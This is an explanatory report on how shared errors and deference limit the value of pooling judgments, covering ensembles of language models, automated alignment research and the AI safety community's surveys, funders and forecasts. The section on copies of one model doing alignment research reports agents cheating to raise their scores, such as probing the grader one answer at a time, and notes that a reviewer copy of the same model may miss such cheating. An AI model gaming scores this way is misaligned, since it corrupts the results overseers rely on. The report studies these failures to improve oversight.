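### Pooling the answers of different models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The models answered 75 percent of the questions correctly on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 98 percent. But when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

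The majority vote of the 15 models did better than 11 of them did individually, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true only for someone who already knows which models are best. A manager can find the best model by using test questions with known answers, and should use the majority vote if no such questions are available.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence for that, because if 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

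Numerical estimates give errors more chance to cancel, because one can be too high and another too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging those thirty typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, which would make thirty equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

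All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated those above it. Correcting for this pattern wouldn't help much, because it explained only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question.

Averaging five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with averaging five answers from one of them. But of 4,928 mixtures of models, none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were (a correlation of 0.98) and little on how similar their errors were (−0.10). These models differed a lot in accuracy, so variety might matter more among models that are equally accurate.

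A simple average of AI models' forecasts can be less accurate than answering 50 percent to every question. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. For 94 of the questions, the answer became known only after the models' training had ended. On these questions, the models' average forecast had a squared error of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

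Douven then used 160 older questions to estimate the best weight for each model. The weighted forecasts scored 0.241, better than any single model but barely better than always forecasting 50 percent. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. This suggests that a group with a long record can benefit from unusual models, even inaccurate ones. But with only 15 models, the correlation could be due to chance.

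On a larger set of 208 questions, the market's human traders had about half the squared error of the models' average, even when Douven used market prices from the month the newest models' training ended. The models couldn't search the web, and developers have since released better ones, so the gap may now be smaller. But better models may also make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

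### Giving one model several personas

A manager who has only one model might ask it to answer as an economist, then as a lawyer, then as a skeptic. The answers will sound different, but they all come from the same training, so averaging them can't remove the errors they share.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways of making answers more varied. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, quadrupled the spread of the estimates but changed the error of a team of ten by at most about 1 percent. When each model in a team of five different models got its own instructions for breaking the problem down, the team's error fell by 4.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Copies of a model that debated for three rounds came to agree much more closely, but were no more accurate than copies that revised their answers alone.

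Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested whether varied answers help a group abandon a mistake. Five copies of one model discussed a false claim, such as that Napoleon was abnormally short, for four rounds. They then received a correction, and Arman recorded how often the group accepted it:

| Instructions to the group | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
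| None | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Five fixed personas, including a skeptic | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Find a flaw whenever the group becomes too uniform | 61.6% | 26.1% |

When told to find a flaw, both models gave more varied answers, but only GPT-4o mini accepted the correction more often. In a sample of these replies, 94 percent of Gemini's kept the false claim and gave new reasons for it, compared with 24 percent of GPT-4o mini's. Both models are old, so newer ones may behave differently, and GPT-4o mini also judged the results. A manager can run the same test on her own model by giving it a false claim and checking whether its personas ever drop the claim.

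### When a whole field asks the same model

If many scientists ask the same model what to do, they may all do the same thing. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this. Each simulated scientist has a research plan made up of many yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. For example, a way of analyzing data may work well only with certain animal studies. Scientists can change the decisions in their own specialty or copy a successful contact, and an AI adviser can help with some of the remaining decisions.

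An adviser that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only if the decisions it advised on were largely separate from the rest and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar plans and did worse in the long run, much like Zollman's densely connected researchers. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only on the same kinds of problem.

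Advice tailored to each scientist's other decisions helped much more widely. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that to get such advice, real scientists would have to write down details of their work that they usually leave unstated.

The models may also get worse if they learn from one another's writing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They trained the models, pooled the text the models generated, and retrained the models on it, repeating this for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

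A single model trained on all the text did best over the first few rounds, because each member of a larger group had less text to learn from. Over all ten rounds, the groups of four did best. The single-model system declined faster when the model was larger. Mixing in 10 percent of the original text each round slowed the decline but didn't remove the advantage of having several models. The experiment shows that the best arrangement may depend on how long it will be used, but these models were tiny by current standards, so we can't use the results to estimate how many models a research field needs.

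### Copies of one model doing alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment research problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

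Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They sorted the ideas into eleven families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy, where *p* is the share of agents working on each family:

entropy = −sum of (*p* × log₂ *p*)

The entropy is 0 if all nine agents use the same family of methods, 1.6 if they split evenly among three families, and 3.2 if each agent uses a different one. When the agents chose for themselves, they quickly converged on a few families. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction, the ideas stayed varied, and the team improved faster and reached a higher score. Asking Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because most of the list leaned toward the same few directions.

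Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found less benefit from variety. Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 used very similar methods to try to train ten unwanted behaviors out of smaller models. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Yet the results kept improving, and teams with more varied ideas didn't do better. Starting agents from human researchers' ideas didn't help either.

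The difference may come from the choice of problems. Chen and colleagues chose failures for which the published literature already suggested good methods, and the agents could test each attempt in about half an hour. Under those conditions, agents can all start from the same idea and improve it step by step. Variety probably matters more when nobody knows which approach will work or when a test takes months, as in much of alignment research.

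Besides producing similar ideas, copies of one model may miss the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to approve the agents' code and to check suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. A copy can easily miss cheating that the model doesn't recognize as cheating. Suppose 5 percent of methods have a serious flaw and an independent reviewer catches 80 percent of flaws. Then 1 percent of all methods are flawed but pass review. If the reviewer is a copy that can't detect half of the flaws and catches 80 percent of the rest, the figure rises to 3 percent.

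Tests that the agents can't see offer better protection than another copy's approval. In Chen and colleagues' study, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Their agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time to work out the correct labels from the score.

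### When a better model is worth more than variety

If several equally accurate models have an error correlation of 0.6, averaging two of them reduces the squared error by 20 percent, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 40 percent. A new model whose typical error is 23 percent smaller is therefore as accurate alone as the average of an unlimited number of the old ones. Developers often make improvements of that size, so a group with a limited budget will often gain more by replacing its model than by adding others.

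The same may be true of research. On all seven failures for which human researchers proposed ideas, the best method from Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents had an advantage because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, whereas the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test theirs. But a laboratory that can run 150 attempts should care about the results, even if the attempts all resemble one another.

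This argument is strongest for a single group working on problems it can score. If every laboratory follows it, they will all use the same model. In the Colombian law test, everyone in a profession that relied entirely on the best model would have given the same wrong answers to 9.5 percent of the questions, and no disagreement would have revealed the errors. A funder could reduce this risk by paying some teams to use a different model, even a slightly worse one, and others to check important results without using a model at all.

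## Measuring how much the AI safety community defers, and to whom

The AI safety community is made up of people trying to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It has no membership list. Its members work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Many met through the forum LessWrong or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.

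One rough map, from an online discussion in 2026, divides the community into six overlapping groups:

- the circle around effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and others who think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone
- PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development
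- academic researchers in machine learning
- people at Anthropic, who tend to be more favorable to racing other companies
- researchers who study how many AI systems, people and institutions interact

Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased software, usually call their field AI ethics and mostly work separately from the safety community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both, so the 83 percent figure overstates the split. Sorting papers by keywords probably also counted many engineers as safety researchers when they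 have no connection with the community described here.

### The 2022 deference survey

Clarke had suspected that most people's dates for the arrival of advanced AI came from the same ten or so forecasters, so he asked them. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on this question. They could also name themselves. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported how often each answer came up:

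| Frequency | Answers |
|---|---|
| Each at least twice as common as any answer below | Themselves, Ajeya Cotra |
| Each about twice as common as any answer below, or more | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky |
| Less common | Everyone else, including the forecasting site Metaculus |

Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not this pattern.

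Several of these people had reasoned together. Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra had written a report there that forecast advanced AI by comparing the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the human brain. As Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the report came out of an effort to examine the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. Clarke also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report as one cluster, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another cluster, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster by himself.

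This grouping greatly reduces the effective number of judgments. Suppose Cotra got four mentions, the next four people got two each, and ten others got one each. If every mention carries equal influence, and we leave out respondents who named themselves, these fifteen people are equivalent to 11.5 equally influential people. If Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano count as a single source, the figure falls to 5.9. The number of others is a guess, but with twenty instead of ten, the grouping would still cut the figure by more than 40 percent. Counting the three as one source goes too far, since they didn't agree about everything. But Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to people in the main clusters, which would lower the figure.

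Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents named, and by how many named themselves. This is weak evidence against his original suspicion. The respondents were volunteers who had seen a forum post, so they may not be typical even of forum users. They ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra looks the same as someone who slightly preferred her. They also had to decide for themselves how much thinking turns a borrowed opinion into an independent impression, or "inside view" in the forum's terms.

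The survey probably understates deference by an unknown amount, because people like to say they have an inside view. One commenter suggested reading the results as a list of whom people *claim* to defer to. Another, who had taken the survey and thought they had probably named themselves, admitted that their "view" owed a great deal to the people around them and to dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

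The survey is also four years old and predates ChatGPT. Cotra left Coefficient Giving in 2025, Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and Christiano moved to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) put the same questions to forum users and to a panel of 14 alignment researchers, but did not ask where their opinions came from. Some insiders interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) listed "not enough independent thought" among the movement's mistakes, although the sample included nobody from MIRI.

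### What leaders said in February 2026

A newer survey covers what the community's leaders believe. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 meeting its organizers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public:

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
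| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as likely as not | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

The attendees' risk estimates vary too much for them all to have adopted one leader's number. They could still be following three or four leaders who disagree, as in Dellsén's community with two opinions and many followers. Some of the variation comes from the wording. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant risk of disempowerment, and others disagreed about what disempowerment means.

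The attendees' dates lie much closer together than those in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, where the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. We can't attribute this difference to deference, because the researchers answered a different question more than two years earlier, before a great deal of progress, and because people who expect AGI late in the century are less likely to make AI safety their career. Attendees who had judged for themselves could also have given similar dates because they had all watched the same progress.

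The sharpest dispute was about what the community should work on. Seventy-three percent of respondents wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. On average, respondents slightly favored devoting fewer resources to the traditional worry that AI systems themselves will take over. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit called this an echo chamber. In his account, the organizers invited people partly because they agreed with the circle around Constellation and Trajan House, gave them memos by central members of that circle arguing for this priority, polled them, and then announced that leaders in AI safety agreed. He guessed that the people invited represent about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject.

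An organizer accepted that the event selected for certain views and that some attendees answered after reading the memos. But the organizers had recommended particular memos only at the beginning and soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want got many votes, while some of the recommended ones got few. The organizer also thought that many attendees had answered before reading anything, but did not have full data.

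The organizer largely conceded Kulveit's point about selection, so the 73 percent describes one part of the community. His point about the memos is harder to judge. Votes don't settle it, because a visible ranking can itself start a cascade. The organizers could test it by comparing attendees who answered before the memos appeared with those who answered later. Kulveit also noted that the question was ambiguous, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted for more of everything.

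Another commenter said a better test of an event's diversity is whether it invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each rival group. He expected the Summit to score in the middle. An attendee thought two or three of the five groups outside the central circle were decently represented.

### Shared funders

Shared funders can make people's errors alike even if nobody defers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each philanthropic funder spends on AI safety. The last row of the table applies the formula for influence weights to each funder's share of the money:

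| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 60 |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **56%** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | **2.7** |

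Many of these figures are best guesses, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that some money appears in two rows. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports similar numbers, with $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. The table leaves out governments, which have become major funders since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute alone accounts for roughly $159 million, although part of that is announced budget rather than money spent.

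A funder's influence weight can differ from its share of the money, because grantees can disagree with whoever pays them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a "diversified approach" with no single theory of how to make AI go well. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If those grantmakers judge independently, one large funder can behave a little like several small ones. But according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they also often reshape the proposals they receive, and they create new organizations to fill gaps in their own strategy. Their largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organization called Resolution.

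The next wave of AI safety funding may come from AI companies' own staff. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of these companies was coming to depend on their valuations. Anthropic has since gone public, valued at $1.5 trillion. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and many employees will become millionaires. Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health. Still, AI safety could soon have far more donors without gaining many independent judgments, because many of the new donors will have learned about the subject at the same company.

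### Shared training, venues and employers

Many researchers enter the field through the same program, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with established mentors. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the side project that became MATS, which trained five people in its first group. MATS now takes several groups a year, each of around 100 people. It accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The mentors come from many different organizations, which helps preserve independent judgment, but such a strict selection process could easily favor people who already think like the mentors.

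Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where newcomers must win the trust of existing members before they can join. It also reports that the researchers live mostly around San Francisco and London, and that colleagues, friends and partners often work for one another's funders or for the companies they study. The evaluation group METR has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography that also found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation.

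All this saves time, since nobody has to vet a stranger, but it also makes it hard to find an outsider who can check a result. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, complained that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers. Danchev and colleagues found that drug claims from communities with similarly overlapping authors were less likely to replicate.

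AI companies employ a large share of safety researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly in company teams, work on iterative alignment, which means correcting a model's behavior through repeated training, compared with 10 to 50 who work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The review also puts safety staff at under 5 percent of the workforce at each of five large developers.

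Employers also influence what everyone else reads. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, outsiders who form their own judgments from published papers will share a bias, even if they defer very little.

Even the people who describe this concentration depend on Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of Transformer and paid for Arb Research's review. Both disclose this, and Transformer's article is quite critical, so the money evidently hasn't prevented criticism.

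### How varied the research is

A community with few funders could still pursue many approaches. A 2026 history of the field records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as new organizations, papers and grants, and sorts them into 18 directions. Foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of events up to 2013 but only 6 percent from 2024 onward, while technical safety grew to about 60 percent. In 2024, people founded 24 organizations, many with one to five staff. The author searched recent years more thoroughly, so these figures exaggerate the growth, but they give no sign that the community has settled on a single project.

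Of the $680 million in grants that the author could assign to a direction, 48 percent went to fieldbuilding, such as fellowships and training, and 14 percent to evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, got only about $1 million, yet it produced some 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants. Researchers evidently don't just follow earmarked grants. They may also be following influential people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one branch of interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. Fieldbuilding grants also pay many young interpretability researchers, but that money isn't counted as interpretability funding.

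These directions share some assumptions but not others. According to Arb Research's list of assumptions behind different lines of work, people who work on iterative alignment tend to assume that progress will be smooth and that models won't easily learn to deceive their trainers. People who work on AI control assume that models may already be trying to get around safety measures, and look for ways to use them safely even so. If one group is wrong about deception, the other's work becomes more valuable.

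But both groups develop their methods on today's language models, and those methods could fail if more advanced AI works very differently. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, depends much less on how current models work. It was once central to the field, but MIRI, the main organization working on it, turned from research to communications and policy in 2024. Papers on it still appear, though the 2026 history records almost no other activity since 2021.

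## Judging whether deference has cost the AI safety community accuracy

A community that defers heavily can still be right if the people it follows are good judges. The AI safety community's forecasts and its strategy need to be judged separately, because many of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened, but it is still unclear which strategy would have been best.

### Who saw the pace of progress coming

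Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

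| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
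| When AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Someone with no view of their own would therefore have done better by following AI experts than by following superforecasters, and better still by following company leaders, even though those leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

Asking more people wouldn't have helped much. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, so nearly everyone's was too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the expert panel that Todd joined, attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts. But the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040 was only 60 percent. Todd had put the chance of a solution by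 the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Forecasters can share an error like this without deferring to anyone. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Other forecasters could have looked at the same charts and independently made the same choice.

His ranking of forecasters is also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the questions depend on how fast AI improved during one 18-month period. If progress had stalled, the company leaders would probably have come last. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economy-wide output and employment by now, and they were right.

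### Forecasts from people close to the community

No data isolate the safety community's own forecasts. The closest substitute is a survey of 421 people, analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most respondents heard about the survey from the website AI Digest. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this outlook fairly common in the safety community, but its analysis doesn't show which respondents belonged to the community or whom they deferred to.

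These forecasters did well on technical progress. They expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, but were 7 points too high on a coding test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. Todd, who joined his panel in August 2025, expected a FrontierMath score of only 32 percent at the end of 2026. This comparison covers only one question, but it suggests that people who shared the community's outlook had an advantage.

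They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected the yearly revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

Part of the revenue error came from a shared source. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for current revenue, which relied on old numbers for OpenAI. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its current level. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated number may explain some 40 percent of the miss.

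Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Over seven questions, the ranges contained the answer 77 percent of the time on average, close to the expected 80 percent, but only 58 percent of the time for revenue and 70 percent for hacking. If the respondents had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, nearly all the figures for individual questions would have fallen between about 73 and 87 percent. Their errors on some questions were evidently related, whether because of deference, common sources or surprising events.

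The results are mixed for the people whom the community follows. Cotra, whom respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey named more often than anyone but themselves, came third among the 421. Her long-range forecast looks worse. Her 2020 report put the median date for AI that transforms the economy at around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. If the leaders who now expect AGI by about 2033 are closer to the truth, people who deferred to Cotra in 2022 overestimated how much time they had. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, where readers discuss errors in her report, one commenter suspects that social pressure pushed such estimates toward later dates, but admits that this is hard to test.

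Kokotajlo, another of the people Clarke's respondents followed, has done better so far. He led *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. But AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's yearly revenue at about $20 billion, above the $18 billion the scenario predicted.

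Kokotajlo's group also shows how leading forecasters move together. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They had just seen METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They may all be right, but if METR's estimate is wrong, it has misled them all. Someone who follows both Kokotajlo and Lifland is relying on little more than one independent judgment.

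The evidence on forecasts gives little reason to think that deferring to insiders made people less accurate. Deference may have made them too confident that several insiders had reached the same date independently.

### Whether the community chose the wrong strategy

TsviBT (2025) argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that deference harmed the community because Yudkowsky's early influence led it to do too much technical research and too little to persuade the world not to build AGI. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure" because many people made the same mistake and no one person was to blame.

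TsviBT says that if someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have explained how it might eventually help people control an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks people could have avoided the shared mistake without deferring less, by saying that they were deferring and by staying open to approaches they didn't want to pursue themselves.

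Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, replied that people could have judged it for themselves. He listed five mistakes:

- Yudkowsky tried to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too.
- He thought a small team could win that race even with the extra burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected difficult problems to yield too quickly, including decision theory, which is still far from solved.
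- He wrote very confidently and didn't explicitly push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He concentrated on AI takeover and neglected other risks.

Dai said that these mistakes had seemed obvious to him and that he had written against them. He argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. TsviBT answered that each question could take a whole career and that he couldn't have mastered even one as a beginner. He added that he had told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer.

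Dai's old objections show that at least one person saw the problems, but not that a newcomer could have known he was right, since almost every strategy has critics. Finding that out would require checking how often the community's other critics from those years were also right. But TsviBT's answer is less convincing when applied to people who had already spent years in the field. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy. If so, followers could have used his explanations and still formed their own view of what to do.

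The choice also may not have been a mistake. *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), says the conventional wisdom until about 2023 was that a global pause in AI development was unlikely. He thinks people were right to become more hopeful after ChatGPT drew the public's attention. A community of independent thinkers might therefore also have put most of its effort into technical research before then.

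The community should still have put some effort into persuasion. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two unrelated approaches, even a rival approach with only a 10 percent chance of being workable should get one of the ten. TsviBT's complaint would be strong if close to none of the community's effort went into persuasion, but he doesn't estimate the share, so the complaint is hard to check.

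Alexander thinks the community has since moved too far in the opposite direction. The older plan was for safety-minded companies to get ahead and then use their lead for alignment research. He says some new members don't know that anyone ever took this plan seriously, while some older ones act as if everyone knows it is wrong. Members may have followed one another, or they may have responded to new evidence. Alexander is also a party to the dispute. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai complains that some people changed their minds about a pause without publicly acknowledging their earlier mistake. When they do that, outsiders can't tell whether they learned something or followed others.

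The second example in TsviBT's post has held up less well. He thought the apparent consensus that AGI would arrive within ten years was somewhat overconfident and partly a product of deference. Over the next year, AI progressed faster than most forecasters had expected. AGI may still take longer than ten years, but for now the view of the people who adopted the consensus looks more accurate than he expected.

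### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's followers might have given him less weight if they had checked how often his past predictions came true. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, tried to check this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began to say that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

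Two of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with little computing power would make a key discovery, and that its AI would then rewrite itself and transform the world very quickly. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, relied too much on theorems about rational choice, and never publicly taken his failed predictions into account.

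AI progress since the 2008 debate has required enormous amounts of computing power, which counts against the small-team scenario Yudkowsky described. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to accelerate AI research dramatically within about a year, so he may turn out to be partly right about the speed of progress.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He still concluded that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

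In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious people may have no failed predictions because they never made a bold one. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still take his general outlook seriously. He also warned that picking leaders for their careful probabilities favors people who have already adjusted their views toward everyone else's, so their followers would be deferring to people who were themselves deferring to others.

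Ngo's warning is good, but another of his arguments is circular. He counted the community's move toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. If people moved because they deferred to him, their agreement adds little evidence.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Ngo that exact probabilities matter for decisions. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic can save humanity in at most one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50 percent. A funder who adopted the first figure might cut nearly all spending on pandemics. Ngo thought funders should instead divide their resources among several outlooks, so that their plans would depend less on any one person's probabilities.

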